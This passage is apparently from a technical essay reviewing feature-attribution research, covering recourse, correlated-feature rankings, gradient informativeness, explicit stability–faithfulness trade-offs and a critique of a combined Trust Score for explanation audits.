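The theorem guarantees a failure only at a single input, but more inputs may be affected in practice. A person at x = 0.001 gets an attribution of 0.002, which has the right sign, and the definition ignores its size. But a user would probably read such a small score as meaning that the feature doesn't matter. Suppose people notice a score only if its size is at least 1, and the attribution changes by at most 5 per unit of distance. Then the attribution takes a distance of at least 0.4 to go from −1 to 1, and everyone between those two points gets a score too small to notice.

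Fokkema and colleagues also built a toy version of an automatic photo check, which accepts a portrait if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. For one rejected picture, the gradient methods, including SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, gave every pixel a score of zero. SHAP gave every pixel the same slightly negative score, and LIME, with the person and background marked by hand, gave every pixel the same large positive score. None of these maps would have helped to get the picture accepted, because brightening or darkening every pixel equally leaves the contrast unchanged. Darkening only the background would have worked.

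Another of their examples is less convincing as a criticism of the method, because it treats the integrated gradients score as a direction to move in, when the score is defined only as a share of the difference from the baseline. For f(x) = exp(−x²) with a baseline of 0, the score is f(x) − 1, which is negative everywhere except at zero. Read as a direction, this would mean that everyone should move left, including people far to the right who can only lower their output by moving further right.

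### Ways around the recourse theorem

The most natural objection is that an explanation need not be a single vector. In the x² example, a person between −0.25 and 0.25 could be told that moving in either direction works. Fokkema and colleagues suggest explanations of this kind, with definitions of continuity adapted to them. The set of options would still change suddenly at x = 0.25, where moving left stops being enough. But people just on either side of that point would share a valid option, so the change would do much less harm than a reversal of advice.

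Another option is to give up continuity. Counterfactual explanations, which point to the nearest input with the desired outcome, always provide recourse when it exists. Under mild conditions, they jump abruptly from one recommendation to another only where several such inputs are equally near. For example, if the model rejects everyone inside a circle, the nearest accepted input is unique for everyone except a person at the exact centre. Fokkema and colleagues think recourse should take priority over continuity when the two conflict, but they warn against dismissing the jumps as rare. Even if almost nobody is exactly at a jump, many people may be close enough to one that others very similar to them get very different advice.

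The conflict also disappears when a model's accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two accepted inputs never leaves the set. The nearest accepted input then changes continuously as the original input changes. A single linear threshold on income and savings meets this condition, but a model that accepts very low and very high values and rejects those in the middle does not.

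Fokkema and colleagues work out exactly which models are affected when people can change only one feature. With a single feature and nobody already satisfied, a continuous recourse attribution exists if and only if everyone who can reach the target can be assigned a direction that works, left or right, so that the two groups never touch. For x², if people can move by only 0.5 instead of 1, nobody between −0.25 and 0.25 can reach the target, so the two groups are separate and the attribution 2x works for everyone who has an option. Allowing people to move by 1 creates the conflict, because some of them can then reach the target in either direction.

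### Rankings of correlated features

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) claims that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. The paper ranks features by their overall importance in a model, such as the average absolute SHAP value across a dataset, rather than by their role in one prediction. Stability here means agreement between the rankings from separately trained models, not between explanations of nearby inputs.

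Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are nearly always equal, and one model outputs 2x₁ while another outputs 2x₂. Their predictions hardly differ, but the feature importances, in units of the features' average size, are (2, 0) in the first model and (0, 2) in the second. Each model's gradient is the same at every input, so its explanations are perfectly stable in the sense used so far, yet the two models' explanations rank the features in opposite orders.

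The definitions are:

- **Faithful:** if feature j is more important than feature k in a model, the ranking puts j above k.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts one feature of every pair above the other. (This is unrelated to the completeness of integrated gradients.)

The theorem assumes what Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property. For any two features in a correlated group, some model makes the first more important and another model makes the second more important. The theorem follows because a complete ranking must place one of the two features, j, above the other, k. A stable ranking keeps that order for every model, so it is unfaithful to any model that makes k more important.

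Under these definitions, stability and faithfulness conflict even without completeness. Faithfulness to one model requires ranking j above k, and faithfulness to the other requires the reverse, so no single ranking can be faithful to both. A tie also fails because it doesn't put the more important feature on top. For the conflict to depend on all three properties, faithfulness must mean only that a ranking never contradicts a model's order. A ranking with ties can then be both faithful and stable, but completeness rules it out. Caraker and colleagues use this weaker meaning when they count ties as faithful.

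Caraker and colleagues derive the Rashomon property from symmetry. If the data look the same after two features trade places, swapping the features inside a trained model gives another model that is just as accurate, with the two importances swapped. This argument does not depend on correlation, so it also applies to two uncorrelated features with equal effects, although they list zero correlation as a case where the theorem does not apply.

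Correlation makes the order of two features harder to determine when their effects are similar but not equal. In one set of simulations, features with a correlation of 0.5 swapped places about half the time when their effects were equal and never when the effects differed by 0.2. With a correlation of 0.95, they swapped 44% of the time even at a difference of 0.5. These figures need replication, because the manuscript gives 48% in one table and 0% in another for a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2. In real data on tumours, two measurements with a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance swapped places in 48% of cases. In loan data from Lending Club, three correlated pairs, one with a correlation of 0.86, never swapped, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important.

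Caraker and colleagues also trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets. In 68% of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated features had its order reversed in more than 10% of the models. They call this estimate conservative because 20 models will miss many borderline pairs, but false positives push it up. They calculate that a pair with a true reversal rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of being flagged, and one flagged pair is enough for a dataset to be counted, even if it has hundreds of pairs. This may partly explain why the figure was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for larger ones.

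### Averaging models and allowing ties

The proposed solution, DASH, trains many models, averages each feature's importance across them, and allows ties. Features that play symmetric roles have the same expected importance, so their averages converge. Exact ties require each of these features to dominate in the same number of models, which rarely happens by chance, so DASH treats two features as tied if their averages differ by less than about two standard errors.

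The number of models needed depends on how close the two features are in expected importance. If the expected difference is Δ, and the difference has standard deviation σ between models, averaging about 2.71σ²/Δ² models gets the order right 95% of the time. For the two tumour measurements, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so it would take about 120 models. With 25, the order still flipped 29.8% of the time, so the claim in the manuscript's summary that 25 models bring the flip rate below 1% does not hold for every pair.

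A tie also doesn't accurately describe either of the models it came from. Averaging (2, 0) and (0, 2) gives (1, 1), which assigns the features equal importance even though the second feature has no effect on the first model. The earlier error bound applies here with models in place of inputs. If both models must get the same attribution, their errors add up to at least 2.83, the distance between (2, 0) and (0, 2). DASH doesn't avoid that error. Caraker and colleagues say that DASH explains what a class of models tends to learn, which differs from what one model computes.

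Neither ranking necessarily identifies what drives the outcome in the world. *Explainability in machine learning* (2026), a post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog, reports that when features are even mildly dependent, attribution methods often rank true drivers far too low or leave them out of the top ten. The post says they also promote features with little or no true importance. Such a ranking could still be faithful to a model that relies on the wrong features.

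Caraker and colleagues also claim that only two families of methods are possible: single-model rankings and averages with ties. Their theorem covers deterministic rankings, so it does not apply to probabilities or confidence intervals. Even among deterministic rankings, a third family is easy to find.

| Rule | Same ranking for every model | Decides every pair | Contradicts the model's order for symmetric features |
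|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by each model's own importances | No | Yes | Never |
| Rank by the average over models, with ties | Yes, with enough models | No | Never |
| Rank alphabetically | Yes | Yes | Half the time |

The proof reasonably sets aside rules like the alphabetical one as suboptimal, but that makes the result about which methods are worth using, not which are possible. One method the manuscript tests also fits neither family. It leaves a pair unranked when the confidence intervals overlap, and the manuscript places it in the single-model family. By the theorem's definition, that family ranks every pair and is unstable, but this method ranked only about 22 of 40 pairs and its order flipped at most 3.1% of the time.

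### What Lean verified and what it didn't

The manuscript is dated 22 May 2026 and comes from three independent researchers. Caraker's repository for *The Attribution Impossibility* lists a ten-page version as a submission to NeurIPS 2026, a machine-learning conference. No acceptance is listed, so the results should be treated as not yet peer reviewed.

Caraker and colleagues checked many of the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a proof from stated definitions and assumptions. The May manuscript lists 305 verified theorems and lemmas based on 16 axioms, and the repository later lists 357 theorems and 6 axioms. The central theorem needs none of these axioms, only the Rashomon property. AI agents wrote most of the expansion from 49 theorems to 305 in a single session, but Lean checked every proof, so their validity depends little on how they were written.

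Other results depend on the axioms, which may not describe real models well. One set of axioms specifies how often boosted trees use each of two correlated features. It implies that at a correlation of 0.9, the dominant feature gets 5.3 times the importance of the other. In experiments, trees of various depths used the dominant feature only 1.3 to 2.5 times as often as the other. Some claims are not proved in Lean. Caraker lists the result on random forests as argued informally and the flip rates on real data as empirical.

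Lean can't check whether a definition means what a reader would expect. It accepts the central theorem with or without an unnecessary condition, and it can't determine whether a tie should count as faithful. It also doesn't check the surrounding text, which states that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

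The logic of the central theorem is hard to dispute once the definitions are repaired, so a critic would attack its conditions. Someone looking for general patterns in data can give up completeness and accept ties, while someone explaining a particular model's past decision can give up stability across models. According to the manuscript, a fixed training procedure with a fixed random seed gives the same ranking every time, and a lender that has deployed one model may have no reason to want an explanation that also fits the models it didn't use.

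## Whether a fragile explanation of a fragile model is the correct one

An attribution describes how a model depends on its features at one input. If that dependence changes at a nearby input, a correct attribution must change too. The slope of the one-line credit model is 6 at x = 0 and −4 at x = 0.063, so a method that returned the same slope for both applicants would be wrong about at least one of them.

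Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, use this argument against a common kind of experiment. Researchers alter an input slightly without changing the predicted label, find that the attribution has changed a lot, and conclude that the attribution method is unreliable. Ju and colleagues reply that the model may have reached the same label in a different way. A label is weak evidence of how the model reached it, because it reduces a long calculation to one of a few classes. Even a two-class model that reasoned at random would repeat its label half the time.

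Ju and colleagues needed a way to see the model's reasoning without using an attribution method, because those methods were in dispute, so they built a classifier in two parts. An extractor picks about 20% of the words in a film review, and a second network classifies the review as positive or negative using only those words. They then replaced some words in the review with synonyms, searching for the version that kept the label but most changed which words the extractor picked.

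With 10% of the words replaced, the original and altered reviews shared no selected words in 31.8% of cases, even though synonyms counted as matches. With 20% replaced, they shared none in 50.5% of cases. In those cases the second network based the same label on entirely different words, so a faithful attribution would have to change completely.

This proves that such changes are possible, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary classifiers. An extractor that keeps only four of 20 words may drop a word after a small change in its scores, whereas an ordinary classifier reads all 20. The search also targeted the worst case and had to preserve only the label, so the model's confidence may have changed.

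### Similar inputs and similar reasoning

The opposite view assumes that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) found this assumption behind many existing tests in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. If it is true, a method that gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg stated the assumption so that others could debate it, and they leave open whether it is valid.

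Whether a model reasons the same way about two nearby inputs can depend on how one describes the reasoning. A lender might score a couple by the higher of their two incomes. Couples with incomes (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1) are close together and both score 1. The description "take the higher income" fits both couples, while "the first income determines the score" is true only of the first. An attribution has one number per feature and can't express the rule, so it must either differ between the couples or omit which income determines the score. Some fragility therefore comes from the format of the explanation, even when the model follows one simple rule.

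Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that counterexamples are a productive way to judge explanation methods. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so it will always depart from the model's reasoning on some inputs. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and neighbourhoods of similar inputs. On this view, one pair of neighbouring inputs with different explanations is no reason to reject a method altogether.

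### Uncertain inputs

Hancox-Li (2020) argues in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations* that fragile explanations are a practical concern because people measure inputs with finite precision, and that imprecision shouldn't drastically change the explanations they rely on.

Suppose a lender records an applicant's income as x = 0, but the record has a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.05. If all nearby true incomes were equally likely beforehand, the average slope over the possible true incomes is 1.2, the same value SmoothGrad computes with σ = 0.05. Using this value as the guess for the slope at the applicant's true income gives the lowest expected squared error.

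However, the slope is negative at about 41% of the possible true incomes. The smoothed attribution of 1.2 is stable, but it doesn't show that the sign is uncertain. Reporting the spread of slopes alongside the average would show this.

A defender of the raw gradient can also reply that the model's input was the recorded income, whether or not that matched the true income. For someone asking why this application got this score, 6 is still the slope at the right input. Measurement error matters when someone uses the explanation to draw conclusions about the applicant instead of the calculation.

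A similar disagreement concerns users who want to know how the model behaves over a neighbourhood. Subhash and colleagues note that people often assume an explanation for one input also applies to others that look similar to them, and may act wrongly as a result. Averaging over the neighbourhood reduces that risk for changes of about the neighbourhood's size. But the raw gradient is still a correct answer to the question it addresses, and a lender could also reduce the risk by stating how far from x the explanation holds.

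### How much a gradient at one point reveals

An explanation can be exactly true and still leave the user knowing almost nothing about the model. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise.

One definition of an informative explanation starts with the set of functions that the model could be, given what the user already knows. The prediction f(x) rules out every function with a different output at x. The explanation then rules out every remaining function that would have received a different explanation. The explanation is informative if this last step makes the set less complex.

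Their measure of complexity is Rademacher complexity, which is how well the functions in a set can fit random labels:

Rₙ(F) = E[ max over g in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ) ]

Here x₁ to xₙ are random inputs, and each label σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, since there may be no single best function.) A set that can fit any labels has high complexity, and we learn little about the model's outputs from knowing that the model belongs to it.

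Günther and colleagues prove that a raw gradient is not informative if the model could be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1. The proof takes a function that fits the random labels well and bends it very close to the explained input x, so that its gradient there matches the explanation. The bend can be narrow enough to miss all n random inputs, which leaves the fit unchanged. The gradient therefore rules out many functions, but the remaining ones can fit random labels as well as the full set could.

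Another of their results covers models like the one-line model. Suppose the user knows that the model is a straight line plus differentiable wiggles no higher than a small ε. The raw gradient is still uninformative about the line's slope, because with the wiggles added, a line of any slope can have a gradient of 6 at x = 0.

Gradients become informative if their size and rate of change are both limited. If only their size is limited, they become informative when the explanation comes with a stability guarantee. The guarantee gives a radius r and a rate δ such that, within r of x, explanations change by at most δ per unit of distance.

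The user needs to know the rate, but the theorem works for any positive δ, however large, so it is not an argument for stable explanations. In the one-line model, the gradient never changes by more than 250 per unit. An applicant at x = 0 who knows this and the slope of 6 can work out that a rise of h in income adds at least 6h − 125h² to the score, which is positive for any rise smaller than 0.048. From the slope alone, the applicant could conclude only that a small enough rise would help, without knowing how small it must be.

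The guarantee also has to apply to the model's own gradients. A constant explanation is perfectly stable, but Günther and colleagues count any explanation that doesn't depend on the model as trivial.

Smoothing can help if the user knows enough about the model. If the model is a line plus wiggles of height at most ε, the slope from SmoothGrad is within 0.8ε/σ of the line's slope. With ε = 0.1 and σ = 1, the error is at most 0.08, whereas the raw gradient puts no limit on the line's slope. But averaging over a large area is not enough. SHAP values depend on the model's outputs across much of the input space, yet Günther and colleagues prove that these values are uninformative when the model could be a decision tree of any depth.

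One objection is that a local explanation only has to account for one decision. Günther and colleagues answer that explanation methods probe the model at other inputs, so the explanations necessarily reflect the model's behaviour there. They also think it is very hard, perhaps impossible, to judge an explanation method formally if each explanation is considered in isolation. Their example is using f(x) itself as the "explanation" of f(x), which is perfectly faithful but useless.

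That answer is convincing for auditors, who want to learn about the model. It is less convincing for an applicant who wants to know how a tiny error in the recorded income affected the score. The definition is also lenient, because any reduction in complexity makes an explanation informative. A guarantee that gradients change by at most a million per unit would be enough, though the explanation would hardly be useful. Günther and colleagues leave measuring the amount of information to future work. Their theorems show that an explanation true at one point may reveal little about other points, but it can still be correct.

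### Patterns in the model and patterns in the world

Hancox-Li argues that robust explanations are desirable to the extent that we want to find real patterns in the world. He mainly uses "robust" to mean that several partly independent methods or models lead to the same explanation, which is a broader notion than stability across similar inputs.

The argument comes from the philosophy of science. An error at any step can invalidate a result that depends on one method, but if several independent methods agree on a result, they would all have to be wrong for it to be wrong. For example, if three independent methods each have a 20% chance of error, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.8%.

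Agreement between explanations of neighbouring inputs gives much weaker support, because they come from the same method and the same model. If the method always exaggerates a feature's importance, it will do so at every neighbour. Stability across inputs can be evidence that a small measurement error didn't produce the explanation, but it can't rule out errors that all the explanations share.

Hancox-Li also argues that, except in a few chaotic systems, we expect similar things in the world to have similar explanations. Two people with almost identical incomes should not differ in whether more income makes them a better credit risk. If a model's slope goes from 6 to −4 between them, the model has probably learned something that isn't true of borrowers.

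I think this supports the fragile explanation as a description of the model. The flip is evidence of a fault, and smoothing it away would hide that evidence. The flip is also a reason not to treat either slope as a fact about credit risk.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggested that stability may matter less to someone who only wants to debug a model. Hancox-Li accepts this when the goal is to check that a model behaves as its mathematics implies. But he points out that debugging often includes improving the model, and for that it helps to know which relationships are real. Knowing them can help a developer decide which features to combine or what data to collect next. In the credit example, a developer needs the raw gradients to discover the ripple, and needs the overall trend to decide what should replace it.

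Rejected applicants are a harder case. Hancox-Li notes that people tend to take an explanation of a refusal as a justification, and they expect justifications to rest on real patterns. A letter stating that a slightly lower income would have raised the score could be accurate and still sound absurd, while a letter based on the trend would sound reasonable but misstate what the model would have done. The problem is in the model, so rewording the explanation can't solve it.

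### What a stable explanation can hide

An auditor may be looking for the behaviour that smoothing removes. In the one-line model, the slope is negative at about 44% of incomes. With σ = 0.1, SmoothGrad gives an attribution of about 1 at every income, so someone who saw only those attributions would conclude that more income always helps.

The consequences can be serious for an individual. Suppose the lender approves scores of at least 0.05, so the applicant at x = 0.063, whose score is 0.063, is approved. If this applicant's income rose by 0.027, the score would drop to −0.008 and the lender would refuse the loan, although the smoothed attribution predicts a small rise in the score.

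An auditor who saw only the raw gradient of 6 at x = 0 would also have no reason to suspect that the slope is negative nearby. The auditor can detect the fragility by comparing explanations at several inputs, or by checking the explanation's rate of change if it is reported. The auditor therefore needs the unsmoothed attributions and a measure of how much they vary, which a stable summary can supplement but not replace.

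### Comparing two neighbouring explanations

Hancox-Li worries that when LIME gives different explanations for neighbouring inputs, we can't check the black box to find out which is more accurate. Ju and colleagues suggest making this question less pressing by testing attribution methods on models hardened with techniques such as adversarial training, or by leaving out low-confidence predictions. Neither approach guarantees that the model treats two neighbours alike.

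The definition of infidelity suggests a more direct check. For two neighbouring inputs, x and y, with attributions Φ(x) and Φ(y), we can compute the infidelity of both attributions at x and again at y, using the same set of perturbations at both inputs.

If the model responded to every perturbation in the same way at x and y, each attribution would have the same infidelity at both inputs, so the same attribution would be better at both. If Φ(x) is better at x and Φ(y) is better at y, the model must therefore respond differently at the two inputs to perturbations of that size. At least part of the change in the explanation is then due to the model.

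The check can also show how much of the change the model supports. Write Δₓ for the fall in output when a perturbation I is subtracted from x, and Δᵧ for the fall when it is subtracted from y. Expanding the squares shows that the two margins, by which each attribution beats the other at its own input, add up to

2 × E[(IᵀΦ(x) − IᵀΦ(y)) × (Δₓ − Δᵧ)]

This compares the change in the predictions with the change in the model's actual responses. Dividing by the average squared change in the predictions gives a ratio:

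support = E[(IᵀΦ(x) − IᵀΦ(y)) × (Δₓ − Δᵧ)] / E[(IᵀΦ(x) − IᵀΦ(y))²]

A value of 1 means the explanation changed by the right amount on average. A value near 0 means the model's responses don't support the change, and a negative value means the explanation changed in the wrong direction. Keeping the two separate attributions gives a lower total error than replacing both with their average if support is above one half, and a higher total error if it is below.

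The table applies this to the applicants at x = 0 and x = 0.063, whose raw gradients are 6 and −4. The perturbation lowers income by a fixed step. The errors are the same for both applicants because the ripple is symmetric.

| Step | Squared error of applicant's own gradient | Squared error of the other applicant's gradient | Squared error of the average, 1 | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000004 | 0.0096 | 0.0023 | 0.96 |
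| 0.05 | 0.036 | 0.096 | 0.0036 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.0092 | −0.19 |
| 1 | 25.3 | 24.7 | 0.0007 | −0.005 |

For a step of 0.01, each gradient describes its own applicant much better than the alternatives do, so the fragile explanations are correct. For a step of 0.05, each gradient still describes its own applicant better than the other gradient does, but the average of the two is better than either. The model does behave differently for the two applicants, but the explanation changes about four times as much as it should. For a step of 0.1, each gradient describes its own applicant worse than the other gradient does. For a step of 1, the flip from 6 to −4 is almost unrelated to how the model responds.

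The ratio also detects sampling noise. If two runs of LIME on the same input give different attributions, Δₓ and Δᵧ are identical, so support is zero.

Like infidelity itself, the check depends on the perturbations. Ju and colleagues show how much this can matter using three attribution methods for text. Each method did best when the test changed the text in the same way the method does. Leave-one-out deletes one word at a time, another method averages over likely replacement words, and the third blanks out the surrounding words. Ju and colleagues conclude that such a test measures how similar two attribution methods are, rather than faithfulness.

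That objection applies to anyone who treats one set of perturbations as the truth. The check supports a conclusion only about the perturbations used, and it can't detect changes in the network's internal calculations that don't affect its responses. The perturbations should therefore match the changes the user cares about.

### Letting the user set the balance

Whoever chooses the smoothing width can choose the explanation. Hancox-Li describes a similar moral hazard when many models are equally accurate, because an organisation can pick the one whose explanation looks best to the public. This freedom is harder to abuse if the choice is explicit.

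Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, turn the choice into a set of weights. Their method, POE (Property Optimized Explanations), searches directly for the attributions wₙ that minimise a weighted sum of losses. With only faithfulness and stability, the sum is

λ_F Σₙ ‖wₙ − ∇f(xₙ)‖² + λ_R Σₙ,ₘ Sₙₘ ‖wₙ − wₘ‖²

The first part penalises distance from the raw gradient. The second penalises differences between the attributions for inputs n and m, whose similarity is Sₙₘ. Users set the weights λ_F and λ_R. They can also add penalties for complexity and for a lack of smoothness, which here means that similar features of one input, such as neighbouring pixels, get different scores.

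With only the two loan applicants and S = 1, the solution always keeps the average of the two attributions at 1 and shrinks the gap between them.

| λ_F | λ_R | Attribution at x = 0 | Attribution at x = 0.063 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 4.5 | −2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

If all the inputs are known in advance, POE can solve this kind of problem exactly or efficiently with standard optimisation methods. For inputs that arrive one at a time, Tadesse and colleagues use Gaussian process regression, which fits a smooth function to noisy data. They treat the raw gradients as noisy observations of an underlying explanation function, and the weights determine how smooth that function is. In tests on simple formulas and a ResNet-50 image classifier, the solutions quickly approached those possible with every input known in advance as the fit included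 more inputs.

They compared POE with SmoothGrad, LIME and two methods that also try to balance several properties, AGG and MOFAE. AGG looks for the best weighted average of existing explanations, so it can't do better than those explanations allow. MOFAE uses a genetic algorithm to produce varied good compromises, but the user can't aim for a particular one. For most test functions, only POE covered the full range of best possible compromises.

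POE's advantage in these comparisons is partly built in, because it minimises the same losses that the experiment uses to score the methods. For SmoothGrad, more smoothing sometimes brought no gain in stability, and the formulas show why. The gradient of x³ is 3x², and smoothing turns it into 3x² + 3σ². Every attribution rises by the same amount, so the differences between inputs stay the same while the distance from the raw gradient grows. For the exponential function, smoothing multiplies every gradient by exp(σ²/2), or 1.65 when σ = 1, so the attributions become less stable and move further from the raw gradient.

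In their main experiments, Tadesse and colleagues set the similarity to 1 for every pair of inputs, even those at opposite ends of the range. This limits what the weights mean, because the stability penalty then pulls every attribution towards one overall average, a much stronger requirement than stability between neighbours. Their image experiments instead use a similarity that depends on distance.

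The faithfulness penalty also compares attributions with the raw gradient, so it does not reward an attribution for describing larger changes well. A user who cares about Gaussian changes of size τ could replace ∇f in the formula with the gradient smoothed to width τ, which is the most faithful attribution for those changes. The weights would then balance stability against faithfulness for changes of the size the user stated.

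### Which tasks need which property

POE lets users set the weights but includes no guidance on choosing them. For that guidance, Tadesse and colleagues point to studies of people using explanations for different tasks.

| Task | Reported preference |
|---|---|
| Auditing a model for compliance | Faithfulness over low complexity |
| Reasoning about what would happen if the input changed | Stability over faithfulness |
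| Detecting a model's biases | Smoothness over faithfulness |

The first two rows come from *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), which uses simulated users to rule out explanations that are unlikely to help, then tests the promising ones on real people. The last row comes from a 2022 study by Colin and colleagues.

Only the row on "what if" questions directly compares stability with faithfulness. Tadesse and colleagues suggest that stable explanations may be more useful for these questions because they capture global trends. If so, people may not be giving up faithfulness, because an attribution that captures the trend can be more faithful than the raw gradient for large changes to the input.

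The evidence on bias is less clear. Elsewhere in the paper, Tadesse and colleagues cite the *Sim2Real* work as showing that detecting bias requires a more faithful and less compact explanation. This claim fits the table only if smoothness matters most for this task, followed by faithfulness and then compactness. No study they cite compares all three properties.

User studies also can't show whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would soon learn when to trust the model and perform better, although the highlighted words would have nothing to do with the model's decisions. A task study can support a choice of weights, but it can't replace testing the explanation against the model.

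### Combining stability and faithfulness in one score

Some audits reduce both properties to a single number. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, propose a Trust Score:

T = αR + βF, where α + β = 1

R measures stability as 1 minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between the explanation at x and explanations at noisy copies of x. F measures faithfulness by replacing the top-ranked features with their average values. Both weights are 0.5 by default.

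A constant explanation always has R = 1, so its Trust Score is at least α as long as F isn't negative. With the default weights, this minimum is 0.5, regardless of the model being explained.

The faithfulness part has a separate problem. For the top k features, the paper defines

Fₖ = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without the top k features)| / |f(x)|

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Ralinirina and colleagues write that a value near 1 means that removing the features noticeably changes the prediction. By this formula, a value near 1 means that the prediction hardly changed, so an explanation scores well for highlighting features that the model doesn't need.

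Their published results, for models that predict malnutrition levels in Madagascar from 83 features, follow the formula. For a neural network, removing LIME's top three features gave F = 0.984, a 1.6% change in the prediction. Removing SHAP's top three gave 0.839, a 16% change. SHAP's top features evidently mattered more, but LIME got the higher Trust Score, 0.812 against 0.729. Replacing F with 1 − F, so that larger changes count as more faithful, reverses the order and gives SHAP about 0.47 and LIME about 0.43. A constant explanation would score higher than both, because it can't score below 0.5.

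An empty explanation can also get a high stability score. SHAP on an XGBoost model (an ensemble of decision trees) had the highest stability in the study, at 0.978, but for some inputs it assigned zero importance to every feature. Ralinirina and colleagues added a tiny number to each importance score to make the divergence computable, which turns an all-zero explanation into equal importance for every feature. Two such explanations match exactly, so they count as perfectly stable. Ralinirina and colleagues recognise that these explanations are uninformative and regard detecting them as a success of the framework, even though such explanations raise the stability score.

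They suggest giving stability more weight when the audience is non-technical staff, and faithfulness more weight for regulators. Letting the purpose decide is sensible, but a weighted sum is a risky way to do it. With a stability weight of α = 0.7, a constant explanation scores at least 0.7, and non-technical staff are the least able to notice that it is uninformative.

A safer rule is to set a minimum faithfulness for changes of a stated size, and to prefer the most stable explanation that meets it. OptiLIME similarly looks for the widest kernel with an acceptable fit. An audit could also report faithfulness and stability scores separately and include a constant explanation as a control, to show how high an explanation could score without describing the model.
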